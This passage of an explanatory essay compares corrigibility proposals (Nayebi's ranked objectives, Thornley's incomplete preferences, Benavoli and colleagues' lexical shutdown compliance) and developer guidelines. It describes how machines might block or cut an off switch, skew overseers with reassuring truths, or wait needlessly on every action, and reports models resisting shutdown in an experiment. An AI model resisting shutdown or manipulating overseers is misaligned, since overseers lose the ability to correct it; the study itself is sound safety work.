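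Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options, and to have the machine learn several utilities instead of one. They prove that, if the person is rational, the machine has no option that is clearly better than deferring. If the person makes mistakes and the machine is uncertain, the result depends on the case, as it did with one utility. Learning several utilities is harder, and they expect the extra uncertainty to make the machine ask more often. But that will happen only if the machine's estimates reflect that uncertainty, and the estimates of an ensemble with shared errors may not.

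### Ranking deference above the task

The remaining proposals don't require the machine to doubt its estimate of what people want. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives a machine five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval instead of acting or switching itself off
2. keep the off switch usable
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that close off future options
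5. do the task well

Each objective has a score and a weight. Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, lowering the total by 8 points. Waiting leaves the switch as it was, and the last three scores together can change the total by at most 4 + 1 + 0.2 = 5.2 points. The machine therefore waits, regardless of its confidence about the task or its estimate of how error-prone the human is.

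The drawback is that it waits every time, like Freedman and Gleave's household robot. Nayebi also proves that a machine can meet these standards of corrigibility and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes a vigilant human who stops every action that, given what she knows, looks worse than shutting down.

Learning comes back in because the machine has to estimate the scores. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure in a single decision is at most

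(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃)

where each m is a safety margin set by the weights. With the weights above, the margins are at best 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8. Suppose planning is perfect but each score can be off by 0.01. The weighted total can then be off by 0.101, and the theorem guarantees only that failures happen less than about 79% of the time. With errors of at most 0.001, the limit falls to about 8%.

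These limits on error must hold in every possible situation. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as a mean square, but a small average doesn't rule out large errors. A score that is off by 1 in one of 10,000 situations and exact in the rest has a mean squared error of only 0.0001. If the machine can bring about that one situation, it may have reason to do so.

The theorem for longer tasks is much weaker. Its conditions can hold only if the machine weights a reward one step later at less than one eleventh of an immediate reward, which would make it a very poor planner. Even at one twelfth, the limit on failures over ten steps is about 5.6 billion times the limit for one step, so the theorem guarantees nothing in practice. This is a weakness of the proof, and the design itself might do better.

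Benavoli and colleagues rank only following the person's instruction about shutdown above the task, which avoids the constant questions. The machine compares its options on compliance first and considers the task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for compliance wouldn't be enough, because if the bonus were 10 points and each task were worth 3, a machine with four tasks left would gain by ignoring an order to shut down.

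They advise designers to build this ranking in, because a machine may fail to learn it. If the training data don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the machine learns whichever answer was more common, and then either always tries to prevent shutdown or always tries to cause it. Strict ranking also has a known difficulty with uncertain outcomes. A machine that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider a shutdown order easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear. However, in their model the person has already given her instruction when the machine chooses, so the ranking doesn't stop a machine from preventing the order from arriving, which was also the loophole in Carey's hard-coded example.

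### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to remove a machine's reason to care whether it is told to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues summarise two of his theorems. The first is that a machine that cares whether people press its shutdown button will try to influence whether they do, as Soares and colleagues had found. The second is that a machine that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often care. Thornley proposes training machines with incomplete preferences. They prefer some outcomes to others when both involve running for the same length of time, but have no preference between a short run and a long one.

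Suppose a machine makes three cups of coffee if someone shuts it down early and six if nobody does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It can give up one cup to block the off switch, which raises the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary machine would average 4.5 cups if it left the switch alone and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 if it blocked it, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's machine compares only runs of the same length. Blocking the switch would give it two cups instead of three in a short run and five instead of six in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

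Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a machine were indifferent between three cups in a short run and six in a long one, it would choose the long run as soon as that run offered seven. A machine with no preference between runs of different lengths would still have none after the extra cup was added. *The Veto Variable* argues that a human veto is an obstacle to almost any settled goal, but it exempts machines of this kind because its argument assumes complete preferences.

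The proposal works only if resisting shutdown would mean making less coffee. If a shortcut cuts the cable to the shutdown switch but also saves enough time for an extra cup, the machine will take it, because it makes four cups instead of three in a short run and seven instead of six in a long one. It also has no reason to repair a broken switch if the repair takes time away from making coffee. The proposal covers only shutdown. While the machine is running, it has no reason to ask before doing something harmful, so it still needs another source of deference for individual actions. Developers would also have to train these unusual preferences into the machine and check that they hold in situations unlike the training data.

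### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. This priority is meant to hold regardless of Claude's other values or how much it doubts its own judgement. Claude may disagree, object openly and decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic argues that training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing, and that people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough. Even if Claude were right and had good grounds for confidence, the people overseeing it wouldn't have the same evidence.

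Like Russell, Anthropic appeals to the possibility of error, but the error is one that Claude itself may be unable to detect.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Models are to use judgement about what people value, but only within limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight. Here too, the oversight doesn't depend on how unsure the model is.

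Giving an instruction priority doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Developers intend the system prompt to take precedence over the user's messages. But Benavoli and colleagues report that in the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

### The case for keeping uncertainty

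Those who favour uncertainty can reply that a fixed rule covers only the cases its designers thought of. Cohen and Hutter start from this problem. In a complex environment, designers can't define every bad outcome, so they can't simply program a machine to avoid them all. An assistant with a rule to ask before deleting a file may overwrite the only copy of a contract without asking, because the rule doesn't mention overwriting. An assistant that was properly uncertain about its owner's wishes would have a reason to ask before overwriting the file too. Nayebi's machine avoids this gap by asking about everything, which most owners wouldn't tolerate.

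A machine may also follow a rule badly if it doesn't understand its purpose. An autopilot that obeyed a shutdown order immediately, with nobody ready to take over, would crash the aircraft. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the surrounding system should provide a pilot or a safe fallback. This is a good answer for aircraft, where engineers have planned for the handover, but less so for a general assistant halfway through a task nobody anticipated.

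The same difficulty arises with the people who give approval. *The Veto Variable* points out that a machine can make an override less likely without harming anyone, for instance by influencing the few people who can order one. A rule against lying wouldn't necessarily stop it from telling them only reassuring truths. A machine that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them well informed.

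Both companies seem to accept part of this reply. Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude at length and generally prefers judgement to strict rules, partly because a model trained only to conform might have no other values to fall back on if it stopped conforming. OpenAI leaves more to the model's judgement because instructions can't cover every situation that more capable models will face, and it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

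The reply is stronger for asking questions than for shutdown. Designers can anticipate an order to stop, and a machine can usually recognise one without estimating what its owner would like. But designers can't list in advance which of an assistant's many actions it should ask about, so a machine that asks selectively still needs a good estimate of where it might be wrong.
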